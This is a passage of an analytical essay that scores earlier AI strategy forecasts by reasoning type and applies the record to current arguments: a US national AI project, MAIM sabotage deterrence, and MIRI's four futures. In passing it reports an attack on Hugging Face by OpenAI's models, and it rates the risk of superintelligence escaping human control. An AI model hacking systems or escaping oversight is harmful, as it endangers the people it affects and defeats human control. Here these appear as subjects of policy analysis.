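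| Kind of reasoning | Claims | Direction | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy with an earlier technology | 9 | 3 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 3 / 2 / 0 |
| Extension of a measured trend | 6 | 4 / 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Argument from incentives | 17 | 5 / 6 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 0 | 4 / 6 / 1 |
| Expert judgment or survey | 11 | 5 / 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 / 1 | 1 / 4 / 1 |
| Reliance on a stated plan | 8 | 3 / 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 / 2 | 0 / 2 / 0 |
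| Formal model | 2 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| All | 53 | 20 / 13 / 6 | 4 / 4 / 3 | 9 / 15 / 3 |

With half credit for claims that partly held, the writers score 68 percent on direction. Claims based on analogies score 80 percent, trends 75, incentives and expert judgment 67 each, and stated plans 57.

The writers were much better at predicting what would happen than at explaining why. Only nine of the 27 claims with a gradeable mechanism got it entirely right. Of the 53 claims, 11 can be graded on timing, and five of those are about China.

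### Trends and analogies

Predictions based on trends did well because they tracked things, such as labor's share of income, that change slowly and have a recorded history. The one failure was Hogarth's claim about the cost of compute, which projected the level of spending forward but not its growth, and so arguably misused the method. Counting that claim as expert judgment instead would raise the score for trends to 90 percent.

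No analogy failed outright, but four of the nine were too hedged to grade. The comparison with nuclear weapons suggested that governments would take a strong interest in AI and would own it. The graded claims support the first prediction, since Allen and Chan's claim about extraordinary measures held and Hogarth's claim about government spending partly held.

None of the writers flatly predicted that governments would take ownership of AI, so the tally has no failed analogy on that point. Hogarth put nationalization last on a list of actions he expected to become more common, and his Manhattan Project comparison began with an "if". Governments have not taken over AI, so anyone who read the nuclear comparison as a forecast of state ownership was misled.

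Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, still compares the present to the superpower rivalry of the late 1950s and argues for arms control. But his evidence shows that the American government behaves differently now. Its AI testing center has a budget of $10 million, which he says is less than one senior researcher earns at a top laboratory. An order Trump signed on June 2, 2026 only asks companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release.

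### Incentives

Incentive arguments usually got the direction right. Of the 12 graded claims, 11 held at least partly, but six of those held only partly, a larger share than for any other kind of reasoning. A forecaster can use an incentive to predict which way someone will lean, but not how far they will go when other incentives pull against it. For example, companies had reasons to cut safety work and reasons to publish safety rules, and they did some of both.

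The one failure, Hogarth's antitrust forecast, rested on a single incentive, competition with China, although several independent decision-makers were involved.

Only two of the 17 incentive claims could be graded on timing, both because Hogarth wrote "over the next few years". The claims based on trends and analogies also lacked dates, so none of them has a timing grade.

### Plans, expert judgment and models

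Claims based on stated plans did badly mainly because people treated one of those plans, China's from 2017, as a forecast. Five of the eight claims come from it. As the government worded them, the 2020 goal partly held and the 2025 goal held. The two claims that failed are interpretations of Schmidt's speech, in which the same timetable became a prediction that China would pass the United States. OpenAI's statement that it would publish less did better because the company controlled what it published, whereas China could fund its own laboratories but couldn't control how fast American ones improved.

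The label "expert judgment" covers very different claims. Dafoe was right about how fast his own research community would grow, and Brundage and his co-authors were right that AI would make familiar attacks cheaper. The two wrong predictions came from people in the AI risk community predicting how the public or lawmakers would behave. Yudkowsky was wrong about what would cause a panic, and Flynn was wrong about whether policy would have to wait for research.

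Neither of the two claims from formal models could be graded, so the racing model has no forecasting record. It is still useful for working out which conditions make a race dangerous.

### The 2016 survey

Dafoe wrote in his 2018 agenda that AI experts saw a roughly 10 percent chance of AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power within a decade, and a 25 percent chance within two. The figures come from a survey he helped run, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). In May and June 2016, the researchers running it contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 responded. Their combined answers gave a 10 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within nine years, and a 50 percent chance within 45 years.

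In his summary of the survey, Dafoe starts the decades in 2018, two years later than the respondents did. He also applies their answers about machines that beat people at everything to AI that is merely transformative, which is easier to achieve and so should be more likely.

The nine-year period in the respondents' forecast ended in 2025 without such machines. An event given a 10 percent chance usually doesn't happen, so this outcome is weak evidence about whether the number was right. The date for the 25 percent forecast has not yet arrived.

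The forecasts also depended heavily on wording, so Dafoe was right to warn readers about the survey's reliability. When Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could take over every occupation, the 50 percent date was 122 years away instead of 45. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the median chance within 20 years was 10 percent under the usual wording and 0.01 percent under the wording about occupations.

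### How the dated task forecasts fared

The researchers also gave dates for 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a best-seller. After about six and a half years, Levermore (2023) judged that AI had achieved ten of them, while the forecasts implied about nine. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, which would have been worse if the predicted times had all been multiplied or divided by 1.5.

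That is a good result for the overall pace, but it is weaker evidence that they knew which tasks would come first. Someone who expected nine successes and gave every task the same 28 percent chance would have scored

(10 × 0.72² + 22 × 0.28²) / 32 ≈ 0.22

which is almost as good. Levermore found that shuffling the dates at random among the tasks gave 0.31, and took this as slight evidence that the researchers could tell which areas would move fastest. But a shuffled forecast is often confident about the wrong task, so it is easier to beat than a flat 28 percent. The method also rounded many probabilities down, which probably cost the researchers a little. In the event, AI did better than they expected at writing text and code, and worse at games and robotics.

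A repeat of the survey in 2022 suggests that the first one's accuracy was partly luck. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the two task by task and found that the 2016 respondents had been too early on six tasks and too late on six. The 2022 respondents were too late on all nine tasks he could grade, some of which had already happened when they answered. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT achieved five tasks that they had expected to take four to ten years.

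Alexander suspects that people answer such questions with a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. In the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later. That is about halfway between no change, which would mean people kept to the same date, and a six-year shift, which would mean they kept giving the same number of years.

Mathematics surprised the 2016 group most. They gave AI only a 10 percent chance of proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals by 2026, and a 50 percent chance by 2066. In May 2026 The Decoder reported that an OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős, and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. The 2022 group, whose forecasts about text were poor, did better on mathematics, moving the 50 percent date up to 2037.

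### How later surveys moved

Researchers' forecast for when machines would beat people at everything hardly changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. In 2016 they gave a 50 percent chance of this happening by about 2061. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a 2019 survey, puts that date at 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives 2060 for the 2022 survey and 2047 for the one a year later. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys. Researchers seem to have revised their views after a visible surprise, and the earlier agreement among surveys was not evidence that the forecasts were right.

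Experts have also disagreed widely about specific events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey on whether, by 2040, AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent and another quarter at 30 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's newest estimates, from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected that agreement, if it happens, in 2050. These estimates are not direct evidence of growing caution since 2023, because the definition of AGI covers only non-physical work and the question is about a panel's agreement.

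### What other forecasting records suggest

The political scientist Philip Tetlock reported the best-known test of expert forecasting in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics. According to Grace and colleagues' summary, the experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolations. Tetlock also found that experts who explained events through one big idea did worse than those who drew on many. Hogarth's essay is built around one idea, AI Nationalism. His antitrust forecast clearly pushed that idea too far, but most of his other claims at least partly held.

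AI forecasts give a largely similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the first 38 questions to be settled from a 2022 contest. The 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records. Individually, they failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of all their forecasts was much better, but still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

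The exception was AI, where superforecasters had given the actual outcomes on four measures of progress an average chance of 9.7 percent and experts had given them 24.6 percent. Superforecasters had put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and experts had put it at 8.6 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no consistent link between accuracy on these short-run questions and views on long-run risk.

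More recent forecasters made mistakes in both directions. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred over the previous 18 months, while company leaders had expected slightly faster progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted. They later revised that figure to about 75 percent.

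Forecasters tend to predict technology better than its effects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that 421 people came close on most AI test scores for 2025. However, they expected three leading developers to be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected about three times as much public concern as pollsters found. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds the same pattern in a well-known 2021 scenario, whose technical forecasts held up while most of its political and cultural ones did not. Strategy writers' claims are mostly political, so their 68 percent score looks suspiciously high.

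Some predictions scored well partly because they had no dates. State of AI Report describes its own misses as "Timing, more than direction". Its 2018 edition, which Hogarth co-wrote, made forecasts for the next twelve months, and they scored 44 percent with half credit. Hogarth's essay from the same year gave hardly any dates and scored 69 percent on direction. The comparison is rough because the subjects and graders differ, but the essay's undated claims had eight years to come true, while the report's forecasts had one.

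State of AI Report also admits to predicting the right trend but the wrong leader, as when it expected Apple to lead in AI that runs on personal devices. This mistake is common in the tally. Hogarth expected a few companies to dominate but missed OpenAI and Anthropic, and he expected heavy spending and a faster race but thought governments would drive both.

### How sturdy the ranking is

Five claims are too few to rank a kind of reasoning. Even if every kind were equally good, chance would typically move a score based on five claims by about 16 points either way, so it could explain the 23-point gap between first and last place.

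Several recounts show how much the ranking depends on a grader's choices. One gives no credit for claims that partly held. Another reverses the ten direction grades that carry a qualification, such as "held so far". Eight of these change from held to failed: Dafoe on labor's share and on security, Allen and Chan on extraordinary measures, Schmidt on the five-year lead, China's 2025 goal, Hogarth on the arms race, OpenAI on GPT-2 and Yudkowsky on the fire alarm. The other two, Schmidt's conditional forecast and Yudkowsky's remark about panic, change from failed to held.

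The other two recounts test for shared causes. One leaves out Hogarth's claims, which make up 13 of the 39 graded. The other leaves out 14 claims whose grades depend heavily on the rapid improvement of language models: all seven graded claims about openness and misuse, four about China, and Hogarth's three on the seven companies, the cost of compute and the speed of AI development.

| Kind of reasoning | Half credit | Held only | Doubtful grades reversed | Without Hogarth | Without language-model claims |
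|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 80% | 60% | 40% | 88% | 80% |
| Trend | 75% | 67% | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| Incentives | 67% | 42% | 50% | 67% | 61% |
| Expert judgment | 67% | 56% | 56% | 63% | 50% |
| Stated plan | 57% | 43% | 57% | 50% | 75% |
| All | 68% | 51% | 53% | 67% | 70% |

Reasoning from trends ranks first or second in every column. The two perfect scores are less impressive than they look because one covers two claims and the other four, and Dafoe and Hogarth wrote all six trend claims. Muehlhauser found the same problem in older AI forecasts, most of which came from a few small groups. Reasoning from analogy falls from first to last when the doubtful grades change.

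Stated plans scored low because of two readings of one speech by Schmidt, both of which failed. Counting them as a single claim raises the score to 67 percent, the same as for incentives and expert judgment. Dropping both, on the grounds that Schmidt was only summarizing China's plan, raises it to 80 percent, the same as for analogies.

A harder test is to compare the writers with a simple rule from 2018 that whatever was already happening would continue. Twelve of the 20 claims that held amount to little more than that, including those on American and Chinese champions, takeovers, labor's share and the weakness of Chinese chips. The rule would also have avoided three of the six failures. It would have extended the growth in compute costs and kept the United States ahead of China, although someone who applied it to China's rising share of research papers could have wrongly predicted that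 China would take the lead. Of the 26 clearly graded claims, the rule gets 15 right and the writers got 20.

The writers' advantage comes from eight claims that predicted a change. They are Dafoe's claim about security, Allen and Chan's about extraordinary measures, Hogarth's about faster AI development, and five about openness and misuse. Four of those five came from OpenAI, relied on its charter, or were co-written by a member of its staff.

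## How much weight current strategy arguments deserve

The record from 2016 to 2019 should change a reader's confidence in today's strategy arguments only slightly. Current writers still reason mostly from incentives and comparisons with nuclear weapons, so the record gives a rough idea of how often such reasoning works. But it doesn't help a reader judge premises that resemble nothing in the older literature, which include some of the most important ones.

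### From a tally to a probability

A simple way to turn a short record into a probability is

estimate = (hits + 1) / (claims + 2)

The rule, which goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. It therefore gives 50 percent when there is no record and never reaches 0 or 100 percent. The table applies it to two rows of the tally, counting each claim that partly held as half a hit. The last column shows the range that would contain the true success rate with 90 percent probability if the claims were independent and every success rate had seemed equally likely beforehand.

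| Kind of reasoning | Hits on direction | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy with an earlier technology | 4 of 5 | 5/7 = 71% | 42 to 94% |
| Argument from incentives | 8 of 12 | 9/14 = 64% | 43 to 83% |

The ranges for analogies and incentives overlap so much that a reader learns almost nothing from knowing which kind a premise is. With no credit for claims that partly held, the estimates fall to 57 percent for analogies and 43 percent for incentives.

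Linked claims should count for even less. Suppose a reader already thinks analogies succeed half the time, as firmly as someone who has seen five succeed and five fail. Adding the tally's four hits in five claims raises that estimate to 9/15, or 60 percent. But four of the five claims, including three of the hits, concern one development, the growing interest of governments and armed forces in AI. A cautious reader would therefore count those four as a single claim worth 0.75 of a hit. The fifth claim, Yudkowsky's fire alarm, held, so the total is 1.75 hits in two claims, and the reader's estimate rises from 50 percent to 6.75/12, or 56 percent.

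Most strategy arguments also depend on several premises all being right. If an argument depends on three, and each independently has a 64 percent chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 0.64³, or about 26 percent. The chance is higher if the premises tend to be true together, but it can't exceed the chance that the least likely premise is right.

### When an old record carries over

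The tally covers a group of writers, so it is a poor guide to anyone outside that group, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published the long essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Dubach (2026) checked his forecasts against events up to May 2026 in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard on a personal website. His forecasts that models would improve by spending longer on each problem, and that electricity would hold back American data centers more than chips would, both did well. Most of his political forecasts had not come true, though some still have time. This is a reason to trust his technical forecasts more than his political ones.

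Eric Schmidt co-wrote a 2025 paper on deterrence. His 2017 speech about China accounts for four rows of one claims table, but he was answering a different question then and using a different kind of reasoning, so that forecast should hardly count for or against the new paper.

When the question changes, a reader can discount the old claims. If each is worth a fraction w of a directly relevant one, the estimate becomes

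(w × hits + 1) / (w × claims + 2)

With w at a quarter, the estimate for incentives falls from 64 to 60 percent. With w at zero, it is 50 percent, which reflects ignorance here rather than evidence that the claim is equally likely to be true or false.

The record is hardest to apply to a world in which AI does much of the research on AI. Aschenbrenner expects automated research to make a decade's progress in a year. The old claims describe slower changes, such as lawsuits and laws that took years. If the decisive period lasted only months, governments might treat it as an emergency and act unusually fast, or they might miss it entirely, and the record contains no example of either.

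### Three current arguments

Three arguments have shaped much of the recent debate. Aschenbrenner predicts a government-led AI project. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and two co-authors propose deterrence through threats of sabotage. Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compare four possible futures and prefer an international halt. The table labels their main premises.

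| Argument | Premise | Kind of reasoning | Effect of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project | AI's abilities will keep rising fast | Extension of a measured trend | Supports |
| National project | Washington will treat AI as an extraordinary security matter | Analogy | Supports |
| National project | Washington will take charge of the leading effort | Analogy | Weakens |
| National project | Superintelligence would decide wars | Expert judgment | Cannot touch |
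| Sabotage | A rival's bid for dominance will alarm other states | Argument from incentives | Supports |
| Sabotage | They will go as far as sabotage | Argument from incentives | Weakens |
| Sabotage | They can see and reach the rival's project in time | Expert judgment | Cannot touch |
| Four futures | Governments will get more involved as AI gains strategic value | Argument from incentives | Supports |
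| Four futures | Light regulation cannot last | Argument from incentives | Weakens slightly |
| Four futures | Superintelligence built soon would probably escape human control | Expert judgment | Cannot touch |

### A government-led project

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". He expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He says this need not be literal nationalization and might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. He also says his main claim is descriptive, so it is fair to grade it as a forecast.

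Aschenbrenner argues that governments move late and then all at once, as they did with Covid and the Manhattan Project. In early 2020 American officials played down the virus, and within weeks Congress had approved spending worth more than 10 percent of the economy. The atomic bomb effort also began slowly. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000, and an American committee ignored a British report on the bomb for much of 1941 before the full effort began that December. If Aschenbrenner is right about this pattern, governments' inaction so far is weak evidence against him. His forecast can still be checked, because he expected the government AI project to be under way by 2028 at the latest.

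Aschenbrenner also expected a frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own, to change minds in Washington. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models came close, though Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure. Trump set up his Super Intelligence Force in October, which is the sort of attention Aschenbrenner predicted but is far from a merged laboratory.

Dubach found no merger, no trillions from Congress and no coalition of democracies by May 2026, and export controls had become looser. He also notes that states could control nuclear weapons by controlling uranium and plutonium, whereas anyone who steals a model can copy it endlessly. Private investors' willingness to fund AI undid Hogarth's comparison with the Manhattan Project, and it also makes Aschenbrenner's trillions from Congress less likely. Private funding does not refute Aschenbrenner's best argument,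 that no company can protect its models from a determined Chinese espionage effort, and none of the older claims provides a test of it.

His wording is vague enough that a grader could count the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI companies as "some form" of project, though a stricter one would require the merger.

Officials have since adopted the comparison. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, reports that a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024 and that the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. Recommendations and slogans can't be graded as forecasts. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants public control for a different reason, to take AI away from "oligarchs". The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)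 argues against it on the grounds that such calls accompany every major technological revolution. If calls for control are that common, another one barely raises the chance that control will follow.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any major power would disrupt a rival's project before letting that rival gain sole control of AI far beyond human ability. Because each side knows this, each would hold back from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that discourages nuclear war.

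Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer critics of the comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence by saying it is only a teaching device. In nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM they threaten to stop a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear program. MAIM is therefore better judged as an argument about incentives.

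Arguments of that kind have usually been right about the direction of government policy but less reliable about how far governments will go. Sabotaging a nuclear-armed rival's data centers would go much further than chip controls, and the US government has already given up part of those in exchange for revenue.

The critics dispute the threat itself. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) reviewed the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for the research organization RAND. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their objection that a country gains little by giving in, because halting its program leaves it about as badly off as having the program destroyed. One of the three later wrote, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that the basic threat "just isn't credible". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence could prevent a race but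 warns of escalation, because only missile strikes would be left as a threat if projects became hard to hack or sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that building superintelligence would create a risk of escalation with or without MAIM, and that agreed warning steps and inspections would reduce that risk. They also argue that a threat can be useful even if it fails to stop a rival, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and might avoid the riskiest methods.

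Much depends on whether states can see what their rivals are doing. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies the key assumption: that there is a level of progress outsiders can detect and interrupt in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Epoch AI's study of Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia offers some evidence for both sides. The researchers found the buildings in satellite images, but their high estimate of the compute inside was about four times their low one. Such images also can't show what the chips are training. Spies could learn more, and Hendrycks and Khoja say security at most laboratories is lax.

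The other crux is how quickly a small lead could become decisive. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*) and his colleague Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could gain a decisive advantage, partly because the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research could make a lead of months insurmountable. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks this might happen within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years. Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so old forecasts don't help answer this question.

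### Four futures

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In Off Switch and Halt, countries jointly build the means to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use them. In US National Project, the US government races for control, much as Aschenbrenner describes. Light-Touch keeps today's arrangement of private companies and limited regulation, and Threat of Sabotage resembles MAIM. Barnett and Scher rate the dangers of each as follows.

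| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher's ratings are their own judgments, and they don't estimate how likely each future is. The older record best supports their rating of high misuse risk under Light-Touch, since the 2018 forecast that AI would make attacks cheaper held. But that rating covers biological weapons as well as the familiar cyberattacks seen in 2026. Their ratings for war and loss of control resemble claims from the literature on AI races that nobody could grade.

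They call Light-Touch "untenable" because they expect governments to step in as AI becomes strategically important. Governments have stepped in, as Dafoe expected in 2018, but private companies still run the research. A country can apparently stay between Light-Touch and a national project for years.

The record on international agreements, most of them voluntary, makes a halt look less likely, and they already list it as difficult to implement. The record doesn't affect their claim that a halt would be the safest course. That claim depends on how likely advanced AI is to escape control, and no forecast from 2018 could have tested it. Altman and Brockman's proposal for agreed capability limits is similar but milder.

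### RAND's review of AGI forecasts

RAND's 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, finds no way to check anyone's accuracy on AGI itself, because AGI is a single event that had not yet happened. It cites a study of 95 predictions in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past failed predictions. It also warns that skill on short-term, precise questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones.

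RAND rates compute trends, the level of investment and the general shift toward earlier dates as highly robust signals. It rates the tendency of models to improve with more compute and data as medium, and specific dates and economic forecasts as low. The ratings measure the signals' consistency and independence, not their accuracy.

The high rating for the shift toward earlier forecast dates seems generous. RAND treats agreement among surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models as a sign that the shift is real, but it also warns that forecasters share social networks and incentives, which can produce the same errors in all three. Many forecasters were also reacting to the same products. Their forecasts are therefore linked claims on a larger scale.

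Short-run forecasting tests give some guidance on whom to believe. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked people to forecast AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. By the second year the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low. RAND recommends holding regular contests on questions that resolve within six to 24 months and giving more weight to people who do well. It says that how to judge long-range credibility from those scores is an open problem.

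RAND advises using forecasts as scenarios. In exercises it ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with their definition of AGI and the time they thought they had, so planners who prepare for one date are also preparing for one definition. RAND suggests deciding in advance which events should prompt a reassessment, such as AI doing more than half of AI research. But it observes that AI has passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable without any dramatic change in policy, so planners can't rely on such events to produce action.

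### Preparation and prediction

Strategists can object that their work shouldn't be judged by hit rates. Armies plan for wars they expect never to fight, and those plans aren't failures if peace continues. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) deliberately avoid prediction and recommend measures that would help the United States avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes.

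The arithmetic supports the objection. If spending $1 on preparation would prevent a $40 loss, it is worthwhile whenever the danger is more likely than 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent. A writer who correctly gives 20 separate dangers a 5 percent chance each should expect about one of them to happen, so a 5 percent hit rate would be a sign of good judgment.

Whether to prepare for a danger still depends on its probability. Preparation that makes sense for a likelier danger would waste money at 1 percent. Warnings about unlikely dangers can be checked only in large collections. If 100 independent dangers each had a 5 percent chance of happening, the chance that none would happen would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent, so if none happened, that would suggest the warnings were exaggerated. This check requires writers to state their probabilities, and most don't.

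Preparing for one danger can also increase another. A national project might protect the United States from a Chinese lead but speed up the race, and plans for sabotage might slow a rival but bring war closer. Planners have to compare the probabilities of both dangers. RAND makes the related point that the argument from catastrophic risk can justify almost any amount of spending if nobody limits it.

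The objection works as a defense only when writers are preparing for possibilities, not when they predict what will happen, as Aschenbrenner does when he says a government project is coming.

### Rewriting one claim

*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, says of the deterrence system MAIM that "we expect it will become the default regime". The prediction has no date, and "expect" could mean 55 percent or 95 percent. "Default regime" could describe an open policy or a private worry among officials. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes MAIM as already in place, so a grader can't tell whether the predicted change is in the past or the future.

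A gradeable version might read, "There is a 15 percent chance that by December 31, 2030, the U.S. or Chinese government will publicly threaten to disable another country's AI project to stop it from reaching superintelligence."

The statement must come from a head of state or government, a defense minister or an official strategy document. It must threaten a cyberattack, sabotage or a military strike, and name AI development as the trigger rather than an attack carried out with AI. Export controls and remarks by former officials don't count. Two judges who had no part in the forecast decide, and a third breaks any tie. The test would miss secret sabotage, but it is fair to the authors, who say in the same article that the United States must make the threat clear for the system to work.

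The 15 percent probability starts from the tally. By the strict count, an incentive claim has a 43 percent chance of holding on direction. Of the six claims in the tables that held on direction and could be graded on timing, four also held on timing, so the same rule gives 5/8, or 63 percent, for arriving on time. Multiplying the two gives 27 percent. The final figure is lower because a public threat of this kind would be more drastic than almost anything in the old claims, and because Hendrycks and Khoja themselves defend ambiguity, which governments may prefer to an open threat. The size of the reduction is a judgment, and another forecaster could reasonably choose 10 or 25 percent.

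Someone who expects MAIM to become the default should put the chance above 50 percent. Suppose an advocate says 70 percent. If no government has made the threat by the end of 2030, the advocate's squared error is 0.49, compared with about 0.02 for a forecaster who said 15 percent. If one has, the errors are 0.09 and 0.72. Forecasters could also estimate whether an official American strategy document will list sabotage of foreign AI projects as an option by the end of 2027, which could give an earlier indication.
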